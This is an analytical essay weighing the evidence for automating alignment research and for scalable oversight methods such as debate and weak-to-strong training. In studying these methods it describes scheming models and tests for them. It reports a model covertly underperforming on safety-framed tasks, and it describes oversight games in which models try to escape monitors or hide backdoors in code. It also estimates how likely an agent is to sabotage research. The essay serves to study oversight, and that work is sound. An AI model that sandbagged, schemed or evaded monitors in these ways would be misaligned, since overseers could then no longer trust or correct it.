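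Under the heading "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly", Leike wrote that this failure need not block the plan of handing alignment research to AI systems, even though that research is itself a hard fuzzy task. A critic could read this as a retreat by a team that couldn't supervise the hard work and decided it only had to supervise something easier.

### Leike's argument, step by step

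1. People don't have to align superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it with the work more than they trust themselves.
2. If people could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level model could too.
3. People can read and understand what such a model does, because alignment research is their own field.
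4. Progress in much of the field is measurable, so models can do useful research there even if nobody can supervise fuzzy tasks in general.
5. If a model has poor research taste, meaning a poor sense of which questions are worth pursuing, developers can make up for it.

For the last step, Leike suggested training models on examples of good taste, letting them try many ideas and filtering the findings, or having them replicate the most interesting results many times. If these failed, automating the engineering would still let human researchers get much more done, since decisions of taste take up little of their time.

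Trust in the first step rests mainly on automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Earlier in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about misalignment to write an internal memo on it, but the Claude models released that autumn did much better in these audits than those released in May. He called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

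The second step is only the claim that the model would do as well as people. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike had conceded that aligning superintelligence might be too hard for an automated researcher, or impossible.

The fourth step depends on having good measures. For scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training, Leike's measure is PGR, which needs correct answers. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, writes that designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, and that for automation it should be grouped with conceptual work. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is hard to turn into a score. A developer would need to know this before trusting the technique.

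### An aim that dates from 2022

Leike set out the narrower aim in March 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He proposed building an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research. The system could then help with the rest of that research. A commenter on the post said this idea was a significant part of their own optimism, but saw many ways that delegating the work could fail.

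He repeated the aim several times before 2026:

| Date | What people have to align | What scalable oversight has to do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | A system that can make more alignment progress than people can | Scale far enough to supervise much of alignment research |
| July 2023 | A roughly human-level alignment researcher | Extend human feedback to work that is hard to judge |
| December 2023 | Models with up to 10,000 times the effective compute of a human-level one | Cover one or two of those four factors of ten, with help from other techniques |
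| January 2026 | A model as good as people at alignment research | Lack of progress on fuzzy tasks need not block the plan |

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike wrote that he used to imagine a once-and-for-all solution, but stopped when large language models arrived. In July 2023 he told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that OpenAI's new team would train the automated researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. The team hoped to solve the whole problem by mid-2027.

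He drew the clearest distinction in December 2023. He took superintelligence to mean a model with over 10 billion times the effective compute of a human-level model. The team's goal was to align superintelligence, but its techniques were meant for models with up to 10,000 times the effective compute of a human-level model. By these rough figures, the automated researcher would have to cover the remaining gap, a factor of at least a million.

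Leike had held the narrower aim for almost four years by the time of the 2025 failures, so the charge that he invented it to excuse them is false. He did adopt it after the obfuscated arguments of 2020, but he gave a different reason, and he addressed obfuscated arguments openly in the December 2022 post.

His answer there shows the advantage of the narrower aim. If a model writes code that relies on an intuition it can't support with evidence, a reviewer has to throw the code away, even if the intuition is right. That might ruin a commercial product with less careful rivals, but an automated researcher only has to be useful to the people who run it, so they can accept losing some good work. The newer debate protocols reject true arguments that are fragile, and the narrower aim makes that loss more acceptable. But the approach would still fail if the only workable solution to alignment rested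 on such an argument.

### What did change

The aim stayed the same, but Leike came to rely less on scalable oversight to reach it. In 2022 and 2023, aiming at an automated researcher limited how far oversight had to scale. By 2026 he thought developers might succeed without much progress on the tasks where they most needed oversight.

He also lowered the share of work that had to be automated. In 2023 he told Filan that he wanted AI systems to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which would multiply research output by 100 or 1,000. He expected the wider field to automate the running of experiments, and saw his own team's job as automating the rest, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight. The fallback in the 2026 essay is to automate the engineering and leave decisions of taste to people. If those decisions took 5% of researchers' time and everything else took none,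 output could rise at most twentyfold. That would still be a large gain, but it is a fifth of the lower figure he gave in 2023.

His claim that people will be able to read the work is also hard to reconcile with the interview, where he said that nobody could look at everything produced by the equivalent of millions of researchers, and that people would miss important bugs. Five months later he added that a model able to outdo alignment researchers at every relevant task would probably be far better than them at many others. People may well understand any single result from a human-level model but be unable to check all of them. According to the 2026 essay, Claude already does most of the transcript reading at Anthropic.

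Some of the features that made the aim look modest are also gone. In 2022 Leike argued that an automated researcher would need no internet connection, no persistent memory, no long-term goals and no freedom to run arbitrary code. The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 study searched the web, wrote and ran training programs, and kept a memory file for up to 48 hours of work. Chen and colleagues found that removing internet access made no detectable difference, but they tried this only once.

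Leike openly admitted the failure on fuzzy tasks and called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. But he also wrote that he had never been more optimistic, mainly because of the audits, which test models that people can still understand. He named no result that would show the new route had failed. The smaller role for scalable oversight is a real revision, but Leike has made it harder to prove wrong than the original plan.

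### Ten papers with one shared assumption

In May 2026, Irving, Pfau and two colleagues at UK AISI published *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which contains the most developed objection to the plan. They argue that the plan could end in disaster even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Leike was among those who gave them comments on the paper.

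Before deploying a new model, a developer needs to estimate the probability that it is scheming. Putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching would be unsafe, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. People are systematically bad at such fuzzy judgements. The UK AISI team expects automated researchers' mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because training for human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss. Some will also be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model it is testing. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but here the developer might deploy a dangerous model first.

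Even if every paper is correct, a developer can combine them wrongly. The UK AISI team imagines ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper describes a test that a harmless model always passes and a schemer passes 40% of the time, and the model passes all ten.

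Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a schemer passes every test. If the theory is right, a schemer passes each test a third of the time, independently of the others. Each paper's figure of 40% is still accurate, because 10% plus a third of 90% is 40%.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming given the shared theory |
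|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 41 |
| 20 | 1 in 364 million | 1 in 41 |

A developer who treats the ten papers as independent will underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 900. Ten more papers of the same kind would make the developer far more confident without making the model any safer. Adding a single test that did not depend on the theory, with the same 40% miss rate, would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 100. These estimates depend heavily on the 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which is a fuzzy judgement. If it were 1%, the chance of scheming after ten tests would be about 1 in 400.

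Debate is poorly suited to catching this mistake because it finds flaws in arguments, and none of these papers has such a flaw. The UK AISI team points out that the original form of debate breaks a claim into parts that together prove it, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. Prover-estimator debate allows for some dependence between the parts, but someone still has to know which pieces of evidence are independent.

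Leike's suggestion of replicating results many times has the same problem. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. The commenter added that people can't check the fuzzy judgements separately because they occur throughout the work, in choices about what to plot or which pattern to mention. The UK AISI team notes that asking an AI system to pick out a few key papers would only mean trusting its choice of papers instead.

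Leike replied to part of this in 2022, writing that if alignment research is no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers are in trouble too, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else. The UK AISI team accepts that people also make these errors but argues that automation will make the errors worse. Joe Carlsmith takes a position in between in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks people can judge experimental alignment research about as well as they judge ordinary science, that conceptual work is harder to judge, and that automating experimental work could help a lot with conceptual work.

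The objection rests on argument rather than experiment, and it applies most to the last step, when a developer decides that a more capable model is safe. It is a much weaker reason to keep AI systems from doing the engineering. Part of the objection could be tested soon. The UK AISI team proposes having models forecast sets of related events, then using the outcomes to check whether the models combined the evidence correctly.

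### Where success is measurable

The August 2026 study supports Leike's claim about measurable problems. Chen and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. For each failure, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

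Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The more telling result is that agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so the study found no benefit from human taste on problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

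Chen and colleagues' results include a mild case of the aggregation problem. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed. If the scores had been independent and equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. Some of the cases share a starting model, so the pattern is less surprising than that. Chen and colleagues report the drops and say that their check can rule out only a collapse.

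Agents may also perform worse when the subject is safety. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes these findings.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a kind of judgement that can't be scored automatically. Ten safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and rated the proposals again. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher about which proposal was better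 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The gap comes partly from the test itself. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 reached 69%. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

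One result bears on Leike's guess about fuzzy tasks. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. The task may be a fuzzy one that has labels and does benefit from reasoning, which would make it a good place to try the methods that failed in 2025. But 92 pairs is a small sample, and most of the other models didn't clearly improve when they reasoned longer.

A high score would not address the UK AISI team's concern either. The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would succeed, so a model that shared the researchers' mistakes could still get every pair right.

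The figures for people may matter more than those for models. In 2022 Leike argued that research is easier to judge than to produce. As evidence he cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. He wrote that agreement no better than chance should count as evidence against alignment research being easy to automate. The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

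Baig and colleagues found that safety researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only among strongly confident judgements, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Short proposals from a single model are probably harder to tell apart than finished papers, so this is not quite the result Leike described. It is close enough to count against letting AI systems choose the research questions, though much less against letting them run the experiments.

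## How much results on present models should count

Proponents and critics of scalable oversight mostly argue from the same small experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Leike and Hubinger agreed in *Transformer* that the crucial test, overseeing systems smarter than people, is still to come.

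Some people conclude that experiments on present models settle little. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) argues this about good news, distinguishing progress in making Claude friendly from progress in making superintelligence safe. Anyone who applies that reasoning consistently must also give little weight to setbacks. Both sides are accused of applying it only to results they dislike. A proponent of debate can blame its failures on weak debaters or a weak judge, and a critic can attribute its successes to easy conditions. Either explanation may be correct, so the dispute is over how much each result should change people's views.

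### Two ways to weigh the same experiment

Suppose someone gives even odds to a hard alignment world and a tractable one, in which improved versions of present methods will be enough. They are waiting for the result of a debate experiment. The figures below are invented, and show how a critic and a proponent might each expect it to turn out:

| | Critic: the test is easy | Proponent: the debaters are weak |
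|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in a tractable world | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of success in a hard world | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of success overall | 80% | 25% |
| Probability of a hard world after a success | 44% | 40% |
| Probability of a hard world after a failure | 75% | 53% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. On the critic's figures, for example:

$$P(\text{hard} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.9} \approx 0.44 \qquad P(\text{hard} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.1} = 0.75$$

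The critic and the proponent can therefore legitimately give successes and failures different weights. The critic can treat a success as weak evidence and a failure as strong evidence, because a method should rarely fail an easy test if alignment is tractable. The proponent can do the reverse, because weak debaters will usually fail whether or not alignment is tractable.

However, both sides must also accept what their positions imply. The critic has to expect success four times out of five, and each success should make them slightly less pessimistic. Five in a row would lower their estimated probability of a hard world to 22%. The proponent has to expect failure three times out of four, and ten failures in a row would raise their estimate to 79%. These figures assume that the experiments are independent. If all ten failed because the debaters were weak, they provide little more evidence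 than a single failure.

The two sets of figures also imply different experimental results. The critic's figures fit the experiments in which the judge could not see the source text. Debate usually beat consultancy in those, and debaters could help just by quoting the text. The proponent's figures fit many of the experiments in which the judge could see the whole problem, where debate often added little.

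### Why the weights have to come first

People have to choose their weights before they see the result, because afterwards each side has a reason to use its own figures. Whatever the result, the proponent's figures give a lower probability of a hard world than the critic's.

Suppose a proponent tells funders that debate has an 80% chance of working, then switches to the weak-debater figures once the result is in. A success takes them to 40% and a failure to 53%, for an average of 43%. Before running anything, they can therefore expect to become seven points more optimistic. A critic who gives debate a 25% chance, but calls any success easy, will end up at 67% on average.

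For a consistent person, that average must equal the starting estimate. If a success would lower their probability of a hard world, a failure must raise it, and the two changes must cancel out when weighted by how likely each result is. Carlsmith adds that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. Someone at 30% who expects to reach 60% should already be above 30%.

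Researchers can commit in advance to how much weight they will give new evidence, as Ryan Greenblatt did in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025). He put the chance that the first AI systems able to replace top human experts will be scheming at about 25%, and gave numbers for how he expected new evidence to change that estimate. Few researchers have done this for debate or weak-to-strong training.

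Pessimists have faced the most forceful accusations of discounting results in only one direction. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AI systems trained by present methods to develop alien goals. The book's online appendix cites misbehaviour, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, as support for this view. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence against it, because developers trained the model to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

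The asymmetry alone does not prove the charge, since it matches the critic's column. If training makes models friendly in either world, friendliness is weak evidence and misbehaviour is stronger evidence. But then each well-behaved generation should make Yudkowsky and Soares a little less worried, and they should say by how much. Barnett and colleagues should give a similar figure. They count everyday good behaviour as direct evidence for their side and describe the misbehaviour as rare and more human than alien, but they do not say how much of it would have changed their minds.

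### What the experiments could have detected

One reason to give many debate results little weight is that the experiments may have been too weak to reveal obfuscated arguments. Irving wrote in the comments on his 2025 announcement with Brown-Cohen that later experiments were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem." He added that this had left too little empirical work on the details, and that he hoped to build datasets designed to bring out such arguments.

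An experiment can be underpowered because its sample is too small. Suppose obfuscated arguments fool the judge in one debate in 20, lowering accuracy from 85% to 80%. A team would need about 900 debates with such arguments and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates in all. But more debates would not help if the questions were unsuitable. If a short quotation can settle a question, a debater has little room to build a long argument with a hidden flaw.

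An experiment like this provides almost no reassurance when it finds nothing. If it had a 10% chance of revealing obfuscation where the problem is common, and a 5% chance of a false alarm where it is rare, finding nothing would lower the probability that the problem is common only from 50% to 49%. Proponents therefore can't cite the absence of obfuscated arguments from later studies as a sign that the problem is rare, and critics can't assume that obfuscation caused the null results. Small samples also make positive results less reliable, because a small study of a modest effect tends to reach statistical significance only when it overestimates that effect.

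### Success rates at a stated gap in ability

A success or failure is easier to interpret when researchers say how much weaker the supervisor was than the model it supervised. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, which use past results to predict how often one player will beat another. They took general ability ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. At a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times as often as the weaker one's.

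Their method had three steps:

1. Models played four games against each other, some as a "Guard" and others as a "Houdini" trying to escape oversight. Each model received a separate rating for each role.
2. The team fitted lines to show how the ratings in each game changed with general ability.
3. It used those lines to estimate the chance of success for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to hold, so the team multiplied their probabilities and chose the number of links that gave the best result.

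| Game | What the Guard does | Success at a 400-point gap | As general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Judges improve; debaters stay level |
| Mafia | Helps other villagers find a hidden killer | 13.5% | Villagers improve faster than killers |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% | Planters improve faster than reviewers |
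| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Monitors improve; escapers stay roughly level |

Debate's score of 51.7% is far higher than the other games' scores, but Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time, while random players would almost never win the other games. Debate's result is therefore close to what no oversight would give.

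Critics can cite the low success rates and proponents the trends, which favour the overseer in three of the four games, but both have to allow for how artificial the games were. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive but never trained them to do it. More capable models planted more backdoors that worked, but were no better at hiding them. The team tested only single links and calculated the figures for chains by assuming that links don't affect one another. They also assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, although their own theory is that skill at any game eventually levels off.

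The trends are more useful than the rates because we can use them to predict results on later models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes the plan behind weak-to-strong research as finding better techniques, tracking whether they fail as capabilities increase, and measuring where oversight stops working. The games used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best models. Researchers could rerun the games with current ones to see whether judges have kept improving while debaters have stayed the same.

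### Models that make the same mistakes

A supervisor can't correct a mistake that it shares with the system it supervises. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models err alike, after allowing for chance. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of two-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement:

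$$\frac{0.91 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.5$$

The team's measure, CAPA, also takes account of each model's confidence and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even when the models came from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. The preference remained after the team controlled for accuracy.

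In weak-to-strong training, students gained less the more they resembled their supervisors. Across 12 pairs of models trained on 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Part of the gain came from things the supervisor knew and the student didn't. On questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers, students trained on the supervisor's labels got 42% right.

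A student that already knew everything its supervisors knew would not get that part of the gain. This supports the critic's view that the experiments were easy in at least one respect. But the tests were all multiple-choice, and the team did not show that similarity causes the smaller gains. People may also make different mistakes from language models, so they might have more to teach a strong model than a small model does.

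Later studies mostly confirm that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated across two kinds of automated judge, and that switching to each vendor's higher tier did not help.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three developers' models and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good models is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people at a correlation of 0.2.

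Mixed panels of AI judges may help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, and judges in a mistaken minority did so 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, correct minorities gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, and the team could not tell whether the mix of models or of personas mattered.

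In debate, however, the two debaters should be alike, as Irving said of prover-estimator debate, but the judge should make different mistakes from theirs. If an experiment uses models from one family in all three roles, the debaters are alike, but the judge probably shares their mistakes.

### From pairs of models to people and superhuman systems

Anyone who extrapolates from weak models overseeing strong ones to people overseeing a superhuman system assumes that weak models judge roughly as people do. Carro and colleagues tested this directly by having Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-expert people and various AI judges. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

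Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear improvement but not far above chance. Consultancy did not help them. Among AI judges with no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while a small Gemma model's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

In this setting, most of the AI judges would have made debate look less helpful to people than it was. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the AI judges probably knew many of the facts already and had less to learn. The commercial judges were also close to the debater in ability. But many recent debate experiments, including Google DeepMind's training study, relied on AI judges, so their results, whether positive or negative, may not apply to people.

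Extrapolation also depends on the gap between two present models resembling the gap between people and a superhuman system. Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage are two reasons it may not. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) suggests tracking how a protocol performs as models improve, but warns that extending the trend to superhuman systems gives no formal guarantee.

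The third assumption is that a model acting dishonestly on request behaves like one that is dishonest without being asked. Nearly all experiments with assigned answers rely on this. Kenton and colleagues, for example, instructed a "misaligned" critic to invent errors in correct solutions and defend wrong ones. A model following such instructions may be less skilled at deception than one that was rewarded for it in training.

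When models choose their own answers, their existing honesty can make a useless protocol look good. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. In their trials with school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge who trusted it would have been right equally often, even though OpenTrust amounts to no oversight.

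They propose measuring how much higher a model scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. If a judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference in logarithmic score is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the difference is zero. In a small experiment with 100 questions, debate did better on this measure than consultancy and the other alternatives. A critic can't attribute that result to the models already being honest, although they were prompted to lie.

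### When the debaters are no longer weak

In 2023 it was reasonable to blame failures on weak debaters, since GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. That explanation becomes less convincing with each generation of models. Suppose better debaters lower the chance of failure from 70% to 30% if scalable oversight is tractable, but leave it at 80% if it is hard. Starting from a 50% probability that it is hard, a failure with weak debaters would raise that probability to only 53%, while a failure with better debaters would raise it to 73%. A success with better debaters would lower it to 22%.

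Elasky and colleagues propose testing before a debate whether the critic beats the judge at recognising correct solutions and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. Debate helped only in the most capable pairings they studied. In the others, judges checked the solutions themselves far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's objections as testimony. If a pair passes both tests and debate still fails, a proponent can no longer blame a weak critic. With only five pairings, though, the team calls its explanation a hypothesis, and it could not fully separate the critic's advantage from general ability.

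If the tests become harder, critics will also no longer be able to dismiss a success as likely even in a world where oversight is hard. If a more demanding test lowered the chance of success in that world from 70% to 30% and left it at 90% in a world where oversight is tractable, a success would lower the probability that oversight is hard from 50% to 25%. Experiments that train a model against the judge are a step toward such tests.

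However, good tests are becoming harder to find as models improve, because the tasks must be hard for the debaters and still have reliable answers. In their follow-up with mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues report that their models had already solved nearly everything in several datasets they considered. They dropped others, including APPS, the source of the programs in Engels and colleagues' backdoor game, because the answer labels were too often wrong.

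Blaming a negative result on a weak judge is different from blaming it on weak debaters. AI judges will improve along with debaters, but people will stay roughly as capable as they are now. A proponent can fairly object that a judge had only 90 seconds per question or no training, because a developer could provide more of both. But if well-trained people with enough time still can't tell which debater is right, the judge's weakness doesn't excuse the result, because debate is supposed to work for judges who are weaker than the debaters.

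## What result would count against scalable oversight

A bad result is stronger evidence against scalable oversight if people said beforehand that it would count. Both sides have made dated statements about what would worry or reassure them, but few of these include a number, a deadline or a consequence. The timetable Leike gave in 2023 comes closest.

### What debate's inventors said would be a bad sign

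In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed experiments in which one debater has to be honest and the other has to lie. They reasoned that if the honest debater "wins against any liar", honesty is the best strategy and training should lead to it. They also wrote that "the model is not working" if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of a debate. Researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

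Neither test had a numerical threshold. In the team's own experiment with handwritten digits, the honest side lost about one game in nine, and the team did not say how many losses would be too many. Something like the warning sign appeared in July 2026, when the critic trained by Wells and colleagues sometimes reversed itself in the last turn while the judge was rejecting correct solutions. Because nobody had set a threshold, nobody can say whether this result counts against scalable oversight.

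Irving and colleagues wrote that training the judge together with the debaters would be "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it requires the correct answers, which developers won't have. Anthropic trained the judge in its 2023 debate run, so Irving and colleagues had already published a reason to discount the rise in that judge's accuracy.

The 2018 debate paper says it is fine for debaters to admit ignorance, whereas successful lies could be disastrous. This partly defends the newer protocols, which give no answer when an argument is fragile. But the paper adds that debate is useless if the best strategy is to say that nobody can ever be certain, and it doesn't say how much ignorance is acceptable.

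### A timetable with a public consequence

In July 2023 Leike gave Filan a schedule for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had a deadline of mid-2027. By mid-2025 the team wanted to have techniques it would trust to align an automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. By mid-2026 it wanted to be mostly done with the researcher itself. If the team missed the final deadline, Leike said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". He allowed for more time only if models were not yet capable enough to do the research, because the problem would then also be less urgent.

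The first milestone appears to have been missed. About six months after its date, Leike's *Alignment is not solved* compared the coming problem to improving a score on a test that developers can't look at and don't fully trust, which is a research problem rather than an engineering one. The exception is hard to invoke because by August 2026 AI agents were beating experienced researchers on measurable alignment problems. But Leike has changed employers, and it is unclear who would make the announcement in 2027.

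Leike also told Filan he was 85% confident that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the chance of success within four years at 15%. Leike replied that this could be a much harder question. His 85% was for a claim with no deadline and plenty of room to change the plan, so no single failure could refute it. He gave no probability for success within four years, a claim that could be refuted once the deadline passed.

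### What Anthropic and OpenAI's weak-to-strong team said

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic wrote that in such a scenario, the failure of its safety techniques would be "a key indicator that AI safety is insoluble". The company would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic scenario, the response could include halting AI progress while people worked on safety.

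These would be drastic consequences, but Anthropic did not say how many techniques would have to fail, or for how long. It thought scaling supervision might be the most promising way to train superhuman systems safely, so a failure there should matter. But a year without much progress on fuzzy tasks could indicate either the pessimistic scenario or an ordinary delay, and the company set no rule for telling them apart. It did write that it should act as if the pessimistic scenario might hold until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

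Anthropic also expected success to be ambiguous. If its oversight research went well, its models would appear aligned even on very hard tests. That could mean that safety was easy, or that the models had learned to act aligned without being aligned. Anthropic thought it would be nearly impossible to tell which without interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Critics who are not reassured by good test scores are therefore applying a standard that Anthropic itself published.

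In December 2023, OpenAI's weak-to-strong team asked what would convince it that it had a solution, and acknowledged that it had no complete answer. Its list of open problems includes some usable tests. One is to have third-grade children supervise the strongest models and check whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. Another is to train a model against a weakly supervised reward model and see whether the reward model is robust to that optimization, but neither test has a passing threshold.

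### What a debate safety case would have to show

The most detailed list of ways to fail is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving wrote at UK AISI in 2025. They imagine an AI agent that does research for its developer in a sealed datacentre. It works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and produces a paper. A version of the model checks the paper in repeated debates, and the developer resets the datacentre. The argument that this is safe needs four claims:

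1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. With those strategies, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl's team gave ε no value, and until someone sets that limit, no measured error rate can contradict the third claim. The value matters because the risk of sabotage rises steeply with the error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs five bad ones to sabotage the research. If 0.1% of its actions are bad and they occur at random, it will reach five in fewer than one run in 250. If 0.5% are bad, it will reach five in more than half of all runs.

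The team acknowledged other gaps. It left the space for evidence of stability blank, knew of no robust way to show that a model isn't avoiding successful strategies during training, and had no figure for how much systematic human error would be tolerable. It concluded that nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

Pfau (2025) wrote in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the aim was to turn such assumptions into "crisp theoretical statements or clean evaluations". The theoretical side has gone better so far. The sketch calls for a proof that the protocol gives nearly the same answers as a full evaluation of every branch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved guarantees of that kind for stable arguments, but nobody has measured how common such arguments are.

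### What would change a critic's mind

Critics should also say in advance what would count against them. Hubinger partly did. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he lists three risks that he had described in a presentation in early 2024, with his estimate that each would be catastrophic:

- Training on text alone produces a misaligned model (5–10%, the estimate he later lowered to 1–5%).
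- Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona (10–15%).
- Training on long tasks in the real world produces agents that seek power and resources (20–25%).

If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic fell from 32–43% to 29–39% after that change. Hubinger gave no new figures for the other two. The good news lowered the total by only three or four percentage points because it concerned the risk he had rated lowest. Readers can check from his estimates that this update is consistent.

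However, none of the three figures is about oversight, and success on present models can't reassure Hubinger much about a problem he thinks hasn't arrived yet. An experiment could come closer to that problem by using tasks whose answers the experimenters know but the judge can't check by reading. Hubinger also predicted that misaligned models will get better at hiding their misalignment as they become more capable. This prediction could prove false, but he gave no date for it.

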